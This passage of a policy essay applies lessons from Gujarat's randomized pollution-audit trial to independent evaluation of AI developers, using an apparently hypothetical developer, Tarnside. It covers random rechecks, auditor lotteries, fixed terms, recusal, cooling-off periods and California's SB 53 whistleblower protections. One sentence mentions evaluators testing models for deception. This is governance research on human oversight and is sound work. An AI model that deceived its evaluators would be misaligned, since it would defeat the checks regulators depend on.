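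The experiment cannot show how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The parts also support one another. Without checks, a dishonest auditor could keep the higher fee without doing a better audit. With checks alone, auditors who wanted a factory's business again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

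### From the trial to the whole state

Gujarat adopted only part of the reform. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's consent. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can choose who audits a factory. Factories pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019, officials only read the audit reports, and nobody was repeating readings on site.

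The missing checks matter because the trial tested them together with a fixed fee and a lottery. The fee and lottery remove an auditor's reward for pleasing a particular client, but without checks the auditor could still save money by not measuring anything, and a factory could still offer a bribe. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore not an estimate of what Gujarat's current system achieves.

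Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but kept their existing rules, under which factories certify their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no established group of auditors and no court order demanding audits. AI regulators that want independent audits may first have to help create a supply of auditors.

### What may not transfer to AI

An AI model's intentions are much harder to check than pollution. Two laboratories can measure a pollutant with the same equipment, but two competent evaluators may use different tests for deception. A regulator could still have another team repeat specific tests, inspect the records or confirm how many people can copy the model's weights.

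Random checks also work better on many small claims than on a single large one. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that all ten escape is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an evaluator who gives a single verdict that a model is safe has an 80% chance of escaping a check. AI audits should therefore consist of many separate findings that another team can test, and a regulator should probably recheck every verdict on the most dangerous models.

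A lottery needs enough competent auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can assess a leading AI model. A new evaluator would also need months to learn a developer's systems, and each change of evaluator would expose the developer's secrets to another group of outsiders. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must do a lot of work before they can start. Tarnside could have the same randomly assigned evaluator for three years, provided it could not dismiss the evaluator or influence the choice of the next one.

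The old system in Gujarat was also exceptionally bad, so it had a lot of room to improve. AI evaluators with a scientific reputation to protect may already be more honest than an auditor who sold reports for less than the measurements cost. But reputation did not fully protect credit ratings in the United States from conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

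The greatest difference may be the penalties. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, but a developer bound only by a voluntary promise can release a model even after an evaluator reports that its safeguards are poor. The dirtiest factories cleaned up under the threat of penalties, which these AI arrangements lack, though accurate findings might still influence customers, insurers and staff.

### Limits on the people who appoint

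Fixed terms make it harder for a new chief executive to replace her overseers. If Tarnside's five release approvers serve five-year terms, with one term ending every year, she needs three years to appoint a majority, whereas she could replace all five at once if they served at her pleasure. A term that cannot be renewed also removes the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal.

Rotating auditors does little when the people they audit choose the replacements. Gujarat used to make factories change pollution audit firms after three years, but false readings were still common because a factory could choose another lenient firm. The evidence favours changing who appoints auditors before limiting how long they serve.

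Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest, suits known ties. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations is important because a harsh evaluation of a rival could also help OpenAI, but it deprives the government of a leading expert's help with some of its most technical work. Colleagues may still go easy on OpenAI out of respect for him, even when he is absent.

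A cooling-off period, a minimum gap between checking a company and working for it, is meant to reduce the influence of future rewards. An evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason to be gentle, even if a central fund pays the current fee. The Gujarat trial supports this reasoning, because auditors responded strongly to who controlled their future work, though it did not test cooling-off periods. Long gaps would be a serious drawback in a field with few experts. A year might be enough for a junior tester, with a longer period for anyone who could block a release.

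Every organisation will sometimes need an exception, such as appointing a temporary approver with a tie to the chief executive when two others are ill. Publishing the reason for each exception lets outsiders see whether exceptions are rare and whether they keep favouring the same people. In Gujarat, the officials interviewed by 3ie gave no reason why the regulator had not introduced the repeat readings. Possible explanations include shortages of staff or money and pressure from existing auditors. If the regulator had published its reason, the public would have known which problem to fix. Evidence from hiring also suggests that exceptions are worth tracking, since managers who often overruled a job test tended to choose people who left sooner.

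### Staff who report their superiors

Employees may be the only people who know that an executive has evaded these limits. California's SB 53 forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain staff who report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

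Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, but must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it. Without this exception, an accused chief executive could be the first to learn of the accusation.

This protection would probably cover Tarnside's 30 evaluators, but it might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed a suspicious change to the training data. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected breaches of the law, but it helps less when a serious danger is legal. A developer could close that gap itself by offering the same protection to all staff and contractors.

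It is too early to judge whether SB 53 makes people more willing to speak. Earlier insider cases suggest that colleagues often notice trouble but that their warnings may go nowhere. A legal right to report does not make anyone act on the report. Tarnside could send serious reports to an outside evaluator as well as to the board, and let the evaluator publish how many it received and how many the company resolved.
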